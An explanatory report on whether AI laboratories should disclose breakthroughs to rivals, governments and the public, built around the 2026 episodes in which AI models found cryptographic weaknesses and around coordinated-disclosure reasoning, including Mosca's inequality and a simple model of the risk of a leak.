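# The case for AI laboratories sharing breakthroughs with rivals and governments

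## What can be shared, and with whom

A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Sometimes a laboratory, or a model it is running, discovers something that nobody outside knows yet. It might be a flaw in a widely used encryption method, or a way of training that makes the next model much stronger. This report calls such a result, ability or method a breakthrough for as long as outsiders don't know about it. Disclosure means telling any outsider about all or part of it.

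Whether laboratories should share their breakthroughs with rivals and governments is really many separate questions, because sharing can mean anything from warning hospitals that attackers will soon have better tools to handing a competitor the training code. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". *Unbundling AI Openness* makes a similar point about the components of an AI system, each of which needs to be judged separately. For breakthroughs, the dimensions that matter most are what the laboratory has found, whom it tells and how much it tells them.

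### Four kinds of breakthrough

**A specific dangerous result.** In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message), which its researchers had found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK was a candidate for a standard from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose encryption standards much of the world adopts. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack took about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 in computing charges to develop, and it cut HAWK's effective key length in half. For the smallest version, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so nobody was exposed. A result like this is a single fact, and once the designers know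 it they can lengthen the keys or drop the scheme.

Telling outsiders about a model's new ability is different from giving them the flaws it has found so far, and they may need both. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit flaws unaided in almost every piece of software the company tried. No single repair is enough, because the model can keep finding more flaws. After its work on HAWK, Anthropic broadened the search and found attacks on weakened versions of several other ciphers, until checking the output took most of the researchers' time. One attack that the model worked out in a week took two people nearly a month to verify.

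**A method for building stronger models.** A laboratory might learn to train a model of the same quality with a tenth of the computing power. A competitor would want this kind of breakthrough most. The method harms nobody directly, and any danger would come later, through the models people build with it.

**A result of wide economic value.** Suppose a model finds a much faster algorithm for planning delivery routes. No one's security is at stake, but the first haulier to get it gains an advantage over the others. It could also profit without using the algorithm. Bostrom points out that even a brief period of exclusive knowledge can be profitable, because the holder can trade on the news that a market-moving technology has become feasible.

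The categories overlap. A fast algorithm for splitting large numbers into their prime factors would be an advance in pure mathematics and would also break much of the encryption on the internet.

### Who hears, and how much

A laboratory can share a finding with rival laboratories, its home government, other governments, the owners of affected systems (including the designers of a flawed product) and the public. It may share the same finding with several of them in turn. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication.

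A laboratory can also choose how much to tell each recipient. The least it can disclose is that a finding exists. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the first public reactions in early December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported encryption weaknesses to the US government. In one post, Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but said he could not yet give all the details. Readers of that post learned that there was a finding and roughly how much it mattered, but very little else.

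The second layer is the severity of a danger, which a laboratory can publicise without disclosing the underlying details. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

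A laboratory can go further and explain how a breakthrough works, which for HAWK meant a full paper with demonstration code. It can also give access to the model itself, which lets the recipient look for things the laboratory never thought to mention. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, though only on publicly available ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

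Each combination of recipient and depth of sharing is a separate proposal. The table merges the two shallowest layers to save space.

| Recipient | That it exists, and how serious it is | How it works | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Warn them to test their own models for the same ability | Give them the attack, or the training method | Let them test the model for dangers |
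| Home government | Report the danger so that agencies can plan | Give government cryptographers the full attack | Let government testers run the model |
| Other governments | Alert allies, or adversaries as well | Give their experts the same evidence | Open the research to foreign inspectors |
| Owners of affected systems | Tell them to replace a method | Show them the flaw so that they can repair it | Lend them the model to search their own software |
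| The public | Publish a warning | Publish the paper and the code | Release the model |

Four kinds of breakthrough, five recipients and four depths of sharing make eighty combinations, without counting differences in timing. An argument for one combination may not support a similar one. For example, defenders need time to repair a flaw, which is a good reason to tell the people who run the flawed system. It supports telling a rival laboratory only so far as the rival runs that system too, as it does with encryption, and it gives no reason to share a training method. Objections are just as specific. If giving away methods would speed up a race between developers, that counts against only one combination of breakthrough, recipient and depth. Bostrom's view of openness also depended on what was shared. He thought openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals was plausibly good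 in both the short and long run, while openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could intensify competition and leave less room for caution.

Existing schemes and proposals differ widely in what they would share and with whom. One of the more cautious is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum piloted it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers vulnerabilities in AI models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. It does not cover a better training method or a faster routing algorithm unless that advance bears on one of these risks. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident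 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also distinguishes this voluntary, continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a defined event obliges a company to notify an authority, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties.

At the other end is total research transparency, the core of *Plan A*, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes it roughly as follows: everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run any experiment that any researcher can run. Only the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), customer data and a few other things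 stay secret. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likes the idea because outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts will turn out to matter. She acknowledges that the companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China, and she expects the world to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors.

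Both schemes go by the name of sharing. Someone could support the Forum's agreement and think total transparency reckless, with no inconsistency.

### Publishing and pausing are separate choices

Publishing a result makes it available to everyone, including rivals and criminals, and cannot be undone. Most serious proposals for sharing dangerous results involve telling only selected people, to keep the details from others for now. Sharing results is a separate decision from pausing future research, and a laboratory can do either without the other.

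In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had reported their encryption findings to the US government but were not publishing their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet in September 2026 the heads of the two companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had agreed that AI development as a whole needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the joint statement concerns a single line of defensive research and the September agreement concerns the pace of the whole field.

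### Public-key encryption and the problems beneath it

Symmetric encryption, the oldest kind, requires both sides to hold the same secret key. A person visiting a bank's website for the first time shares no key with the bank, and an eavesdropper may intercept one sent over the connection. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The bank publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, which alone can decrypt it. In practice, the two sides mostly use public-key methods to agree on a shared secret, then encrypt everything else symmetrically. Open Quantum Safe's *Post-quantum cryptography* explains that every "https" page relies on this step.

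RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, shows how a bank can publish what customers need to encrypt messages while keeping secret what it needs to decrypt them. In a small example, the bank chooses two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, together with the number 3. To send the message "4", a customer raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The bank raises 20 to the power of its secret number, 7, and divides by 22, which leaves the original 4 as the remainder. Anyone who knows that 22 is 2 × 11 can work out the secret number by subtracting one from each prime, multiplying the results to get 10, and finding the number which, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10.

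Finding the prime factors of 22 is easy enough for a child, but real keys use products hundreds of digits long. Multiplying two large primes is quick, while recovering them from the product is very slow. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* estimates that it would take a conventional computer billions of years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common family of methods, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in reverse.

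"Hard" means that capable people have tried for decades and have published no fast solution. Nobody has proved that none exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) notes that encryption therefore rests on an unproven assumption, and that someone could find a fast algorithm at any time. Public-key methods are more exposed to this than symmetric ones because only a few mathematical structures let strangers agree on a secret in public, while there are countless ways to scramble data thoroughly.

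The assumption has already failed once in theory. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor large numbers efficiently on a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster. No one has announced a machine large enough to run it against real keys, and NIST cites expert estimates that one could be a few years to a few decades away. Messages sent today are still at risk, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic and keep it until they can read it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the encryption protects future messages but not those already recorded.

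The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, is designed to withstand quantum computers but runs on ordinary ones. It relies on different mathematical problems. NIST finalised its first three standards in 2024, using problems about lattices (regular grids of points, here in very many dimensions) and hash functions (which scramble data irreversibly). These problems, too, are only believed to be hard, so a new method of attack could still break the encryption using an ordinary computer. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had passed early rounds of NIST's scrutiny, with about an hour of computing on a standard PC. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026 an attack developed with AI assistance appeared to push McEliece, a scheme that had survived for nearly fifty years, below NIST's security threshold.

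NIST says it can take 10 to 20 years for a newly standardised algorithm to be fully integrated into the world's information systems, partly because companies must first build it into their products. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world is already choosing new ones and can still discard the weak candidates. This holds for schemes like HAWK, which were still under review, but is less reassuring for the older methods that everybody still uses.

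### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has argued for decades about whom to tell of a flaw, and its usual answer is coordinated disclosure: tell those who can repair the flaw first, and the public only after they have had time to act. The reasoning, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets it out, is that a public warning with no remedy attached can hand attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled such cases.)

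Typically, a finder reports a flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor checks the report and prepares a fix. If many vendors are involved, or the finder and the vendor cannot agree, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. The finder and vendor then announce the flaw and the fix together on an agreed date, and the deployers, who run the software, install the fix. If they cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish everything, which practitioners call full disclosure. Participants keep asking "Who else needs to know what, and when?", and the process ends when nobody else needs to know anything. Security specialists still disagree about much of this, and CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* attributes most of the disagreement to questions of when to disclose, how much detail to give and whom to tell.

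*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes extending the system for disclosing software vulnerabilities to cover AI abilities. Developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous new ability to a coordinator inside the US government, who would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for it. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public knowledge. By the paper's own account, the analogy is loose, because a vendor can patch a program, whereas responding to an ability may require many organisations to take a long list of precautions.

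A flaw in the mathematics of encryption poses a different problem for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic could contact the people who designed HAWK, but RSA has no single vendor to notify. Thousands of companies have built it into their products, and the repair is for all of them to stop using it. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are involved and as they have to keep quiet for longer. With thousands of companies involved and a repair that can take a decade or more, waiting until it is finished to warn the public is hardly an option. The companies have to be told to stop using RSA long before most of them have done so, and that warning will also reach adversaries.

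## How AI-found weaknesses in encryption were reported in 2026

Between June and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported three sets of weaknesses that their models had found in encryption. In July Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, along with an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. On 30 November it published papers on the lattice problems behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The two companies reported the third set, which concerns encryption already in use, to the US government. As of 8 December, neither they nor the government had publicly named the affected methods. News coverage often conflated the lattice papers with the withheld weaknesses, although the companies say they are unrelated.

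### July: Anthropic publishes in full

An international team that included Leo Ducas, with members at Leiden and at a Dutch research institute, developed HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic tried Claude Mythos Preview on it. The employee who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The employee's help was mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas.

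In 60 hours of work, the model cut the number of steps needed to recover the smallest kind of HAWK key from 2^64 to 2^38. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need nearly 600 years for the larger number and less than five minutes for the smaller. Each step in a real attack takes longer, but the ratio is the same. Anthropic reported that larger HAWK keys were still impractical to break. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

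A researcher posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, counted about five hours from the post until a cryptographer replied that the result was correct, and about 17 hours until the designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process. The designers confirmed the attack themselves before withdrawing HAWK, according to The Hacker News (2026). Qtonic Quantum points out that the 17 hours don't measure how long anyone needed to evaluate the attack. The designers had known about it since June.

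The AES result was more modest. The basic version of AES scrambles data by repeating the same operation for ten rounds, and cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's model made the best known attack on the seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster. Still, nobody could carry out the attack, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing (about 40 million trillion trillion). No software in use had to change because of either result.

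Anthropic withheld very little about the two main attacks. It published both papers, demonstration code for HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning on AES. For some later findings, it announced the result but withheld the details until it understood them better. One of these was an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack ran in under an hour on a desktop computer but worked on only 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds.

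Two people took nearly a month to verify the AES attack. Anthropic's researchers were not cryptographers, and they spent several hundred hours learning enough of the field to validate the model's claim. A laboratory that reports a flaw before verifying it risks raising a false alarm, but waiting leaves users exposed for longer. The delay did no harm in July because nobody relied on HAWK or on seven-round AES.

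Anthropic ended its July post by asking how researchers should respond if a model later found a weakness that attackers could use immediately. It suggested that academia, governments and industry would all need to help answer that question.

### Autumn: private reports to the government

According to press accounts, Anthropic had found something closer to that case within about three months. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had "promptly" reported them to the US government. The companies declined to publish exactly when they found them.

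The published dates come from unnamed sources. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated the result in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) gives the same sequence but says OpenAI reproduced "much of" the result, which suggests the replication was incomplete.

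A Reuters story of 6 December, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If that is right, the NSA probably knew of the weakness by October, a month or two before the public heard anything. But the agency could have asked for a pause because of Anthropic's general progress, before it had a report of this particular flaw.

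Some companies that run large parts of the internet also heard in advance. Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed a briefing but not when it took place. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy. He adds that anyone who broke the promise would risk losing access to the most important event of their career.

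### 25 to 30 November: rumours and the lattice papers

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was almost certain the laboratories were "sitting on one or more bombshells". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the post and Aaronson's prediction that some of the new algorithms would break encryption already in use. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that by the weekend people were speculating that models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A fast, practical method for solving all such problems would break public-key encryption altogether.

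Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks much of the early talk mistook Aaronson's prediction for a report of a break he knew of. Aaronson (2026) defended himself on 30 November in *Now It Can Be Told*, saying that commenters on his blog had asked him directly whether something was coming and he had refused to lie. He was confident that one real result existed, and he had heard many rumours of worse things that he could neither trace to a source nor dismiss. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying", and at least one person demanded that his university fire him.

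The real result he had heard about was in Anthropic's lattice papers. Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title on 29 November, and someone unscrambled it the next morning. Anthropic published the papers that evening.

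The main paper concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST wants the world to adopt. ML-KEM lets two strangers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the mathematical problems behind them faster than any earlier method, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

An algorithm can be faster in theory and useless in practice because theorists compare how the number of steps grows as keys get longer. In an invented example, an old method takes 2^n steps for a key of length n, and a new one takes n^3 times a trillion trillion steps. At length 64, the old method needs about 10^19 steps and the new one about 10^29. At length 128, the old method needs about 10^38 and the new one about 10^30. The new method is "asymptotically" faster, meaning faster once keys are long enough, but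 an attacker facing short keys would use the old one. Anthropic said that its algorithm was still dramatically slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use, and that it had tried and failed to turn the result into a practical attack.

Aaronson, writing before the papers were out and assuming the result was correct, concluded more starkly that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", because the underlying problems no longer counted as hard for a quantum computer. He also gave three reasons not to worry yet. The attack needs a quantum computer, its running time is impractical even on a large one, and systems that use these standards today generally don't rely on them alone. He and Anthropic disagree mostly about how much to fear later improvements. He expects that researchers can often make an impractical algorithm faster. Anthropic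 still thinks ML-KEM and ML-DSA are among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but it said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular and compact kind that both standards use. Three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

The review group released its own judgement that evening and saw no short-term danger. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's account with the papers and with that independent judgement. Aaronson's remaining complaint was that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours began, given that nothing was in imminent danger.

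### 2 December: the government's warning

Two days later, on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" that made some encryption in use today less secure. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. Both details suggested that the NSA did not mean Anthropic's papers, but it was unclear at the time which discoveries it did mean.

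The NSA also published technical guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for national security systems, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet switch. The agency did not say that any of the listed methods had become weaker.

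On the same day, the NSA issued a second statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own release had used the phrase "significant threat", as quoted in Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), a Futurism story of 3 December. Both descriptions can be true, because an attack that needs great skill and a huge amount of computing is a serious threat to military secrets but a remote one to most people's bank accounts. But the agencies did not explain the difference, and Futurism's headline went further than anything the NSA had announced.

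Eight companies endorsed the guidance that evening: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare then told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Others with experience of the field were calmer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the move was a strategic priority rather than an emergency. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. The experts were right about the public evidence, but the important evidence had not been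 released.

In a short statement late on 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to speed up their plans aggressively and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. Soghoian noticed that NIST based its confidence on "the research Anthropic reported", which appears to mean the published lattice papers, and did not assess the findings that the companies had disclosed in private.

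### 5 December: the joint statement

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA's warning referred to weaknesses their own researchers had found. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and would finish moving their critical systems sooner.

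They still did not name an affected algorithm or say how much weaker it had become. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards on their models, including the ones customers use, so that nobody could use the models to develop new attacks on common encryption.

The White House circulated the companies' statement that day, along with a prepared statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. A US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Their public statement was therefore the joint work of the companies and an intelligence service, and outsiders can't tell which omissions each of them wanted.

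### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI and Anthropic say they found the weaknesses separately, while The New York Times' sources say OpenAI replicated what Anthropic already knew. "Replicated" could mean that OpenAI received Anthropic's method and confirmed that it worked, which would contradict the companies' joint statement. It could also mean that OpenAI heard there was a weakness in elliptic curves and had its own model look for it, or that its researchers knew nothing of Anthropic's work and found the same weakness a month later. The last two readings both fit the word "separately", but they have very different implications for how easily a third party could find the weakness, because someone who has heard that a flaw exists knows where to direct their computing power. The newspaper may also be describing only one of the weaknesses, since the companies refer to several. Outsiders can't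 settle the matter without the timelines that the companies are withholding.

Reuters' sources say that three of the laboratories paused, including Google, which brought its cryptography research to a standstill in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November, and The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited Goldwasser's warning against slowing legitimate research. This is hard to square with a pause, although the companies could have disliked a pause and still observed it.

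The NSA told The New York Times that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" but collaborating with the laboratories on defence while advancing research. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described the agency as pushing back on the reports. In the quoted words, the NSA disputes the effect of its actions but does not say whether it asked anyone to stop a particular line of work. Sam Altman came closest to an explanation when he said, on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, that the government had correctly decided it gets to determine "who sees what when" in this area.

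Most likely, the NSA made a request, the companies stopped at least some of their work, and everyone involved prefers not to call it a pause. Nobody had confirmed this on the record by 8 December. Soghoian makes a stronger claim than Reuters, writing that the NSA has already "shut down" the research. Reuters reported that the companies paused at the agency's request and that the NSA was still considering rules for future work.

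Several people have said the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, but for different reasons, and some of the evidence is thin. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods listed in the NSA's guidance that someone had found an attack on common 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers. The guidance alone is weak evidence for this, because those methods lack approval for the government's most sensitive systems and the NSA had reason to want them removed anyway. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a NIST-approved curve used across much of the internet, was broken. He added that cryptographers call something "broken" if any attack beats its promised level of security, however much computation the attack still needs. The New York Times' sources said the weakness affects a "weaker version"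 of elliptic-curve cryptography and does not need a quantum computer. These accounts are reasonably consistent, but they may all come from the same small group of insiders, in which case their agreement adds little. Only Prince publicly extended the warning to RSA.

### Speed and confusion

The table compares how each finding reached the public.

| Finding | First outsiders to hear | Wait before the public heard | What the public received |
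|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | The designers, in June | Four to eight weeks | Paper and demonstration code |
| Lattice papers | US government and outside cryptographers, date not public | Not public | Papers, proofs and an outside review |
| Withheld weaknesses | US government, apparently by October | One to two months, if press accounts are right | A warning that named no affected algorithm |

The HAWK designers and the US government seem to have had roughly the same head start, so secrecy before the announcements can't explain why one went smoothly and the other caused alarm. Anyone who doubted Anthropic in July could run the code, while people who doubted the NSA in December could only look for hints in what it had published.

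HAWK was also an unusually easy case, because its designers could withdraw it and anyone could check the attack. It gives little guidance on how quickly laboratories could safely publish a flaw in encryption that billions of people use.

The vaguer December warning did prompt some well-informed organisations to act. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December, one day after the NSA's advisory, that they were moving away from P-256. Organisations without expert staff or a private briefing had less information. The NSA had told them to hurry, while former officials were telling them to stay calm. Soghoian worries that the alarm will rush them into a replacement without enough planning and testing, which could cost more and take important systems offline. He thinks the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of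 the NSA, which much of the field distrusts.

The timing of two announcements made matters worse. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said it had become less confident in the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told everyone to adopt those standards faster. The NSA's advice was sound if the older methods had the more pressing problem, but ordinary readers could not have known that these were separate discoveries.

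People guessed at the missing details, and some made things up. Bitcoin fell sharply. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, claimed online that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the factoring problem behind RSA. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it. Such denials are risky for a laboratory that is keeping a real finding secret, because each false rumour it denies leaves an adversary fewer possibilities to consider, and staying silent about the next one starts to look like confirmation.

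Some of the confusion was avoidable. The two most useful facts in the joint statement of 5 December were that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. The companies or the government could have published both facts with the warning three days earlier, since neither would have shown an attacker how to exploit anything.

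## The national-security argument: warning time before others find the same thing

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test unreleased models for the ability to break encryption partly because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". This is warning time, the time defenders have between learning of a danger and an adversary being able to use it. The national-security argument for disclosure is that laboratories should make it as long as they can:

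- An adversary will probably find the same thing without help.
- Building a defence takes a long time.
- Defenders who hear of the danger start sooner than those who don't.
- So a laboratory that keeps quiet leaves people exposed for longer.

The argument also assumes that telling defenders doesn't tell the adversary, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

Encryption is a good example of how slow defence can be. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that many organisations don't know which encryption methods they use, and that upgrading can mean physically replacing equipment. It is less certain that a warning gets defenders moving. Axios noted that even the companies that signed the August 2026 open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks made no commitments and set no deadlines in it. Detailed knowledge seems to work better. Anthropic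 and OpenAI, who know exactly what their models found, brought their own encryption migration forward by years.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a test of whether an organisation is replacing its encryption soon enough. He had quantum computers in mind, but the test works for any future method of breaking encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until an adversary can break the present encryption. If x + y > z, the organisation is already too late to protect all its data.

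The sum includes x because the organisation's sound encryption, in place after y years, won't protect messages recorded before then. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, anyone who records a connection and later breaks its public-key step can work out the shared key and read the whole conversation without breaking the symmetric cipher. The last vulnerable message is sent just before migration finishes in year y and must stay secret for another x years, until year x + y.

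Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 25 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 15 years. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 32 years, which is more than 15. An adversary who records the last vulnerable message in year 7 can read it in year 15, although it should stay secret until year 32. To protect every record, the hospital would have had to finish migrating ten years ago. A retailer whose delivery addresses are sensitive for only 2 years would be safe with the same migration time, because 2 + 7 is less than 15.

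Now suppose a laboratory finds a weakness that an adversary will rediscover in two years. The retailer fails too, because 9 years is more than 2. A warning can shorten the migration, though not the time for which data must stay secret, and each year saved on the migration protects a year's worth of new messages.

The recording problem mostly doesn't apply to digital signatures, because a forger needs a working attack while people still trust the old signing key. For signatures, the comparison is therefore usually just between y and z.

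### When telling lowers the risk

Mosca's inequality takes as given the date when encryption will be broken. A laboratory with a secret doesn't know when an adversary will find it, and may bring that date forward by telling someone who leaks. A small model can be used to compare the danger of independent discovery with the danger of a leak.

Suppose an adversary rediscovers the finding at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance that it still hasn't found it after t years is e^(−rt). Defenders finish the repair in D years if the laboratory tells them, and in S years if it stays silent and they have to learn of the problem another way. Let q be the chance that telling them immediately leaks the finding to the adversary.

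If the laboratory stays silent, defenders finish before the adversary finds the flaw with probability exp(−rS). If it tells them, they finish first only if nothing leaks and the adversary finds nothing for D years. The probability of that is (1 − q) × exp(−rD). Telling is safer when

(1 − q) × exp(−rD) > exp(−rS),

which rearranges to

**q < 1 − exp(−r(S − D)).**

Suppose D = 0.5 and S = 3, which is roughly how far Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration. If the median time to rediscovery is six months, r is about 1.39. Silence gives the adversary an extra two and a half years, or five six-month periods, with an even chance of success in each. The chance of failing in all five is 1 in 32, so telling lowers the risk unless the chance of a leak is above 31 in 32, or about 97%.

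Slower rediscovery gives a very different answer. With r = 0.057, close to the yearly figure that *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports for secretly held software flaws, the threshold is about 13%. A laboratory might accept those odds when briefing a few trusted engineers, but probably not when briefing thousands of companies.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for a mathematical weakness found by AI, and any value for q is a guess. The model also assumes a single adversary, a constant rate and a repair that protects everyone at once. In practice, a warning without details can raise r because others learn where to look, and a migration protects some users years before others.

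The rule also shows which choice is safer, but not by how much. Suppose migration takes ten years if the laboratory tells people and twelve if it doesn't, and the median time to rediscovery is six months. The threshold is still high, about 94%. But the chance of finishing migration before the adversary rediscovers the result is about one in a million with a warning and one in 17 million without, so the warning makes almost no difference to which happens first.

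For encryption, it makes more sense to measure how long people are exposed. In the ten-year example, a warning that doesn't leak cuts average exposure by two years. Even if the finding leaked on the first day, exposure would be about 15 months shorter than if no one were warned, because the repair would finish sooner. This measure strengthens the case for sharing the finding, but it treats every month of exposure as equally harmful. An intelligence agency might use a flaw against a few targets, while a public leak could give it to every criminal group at once.

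### What older studies found about rediscovery

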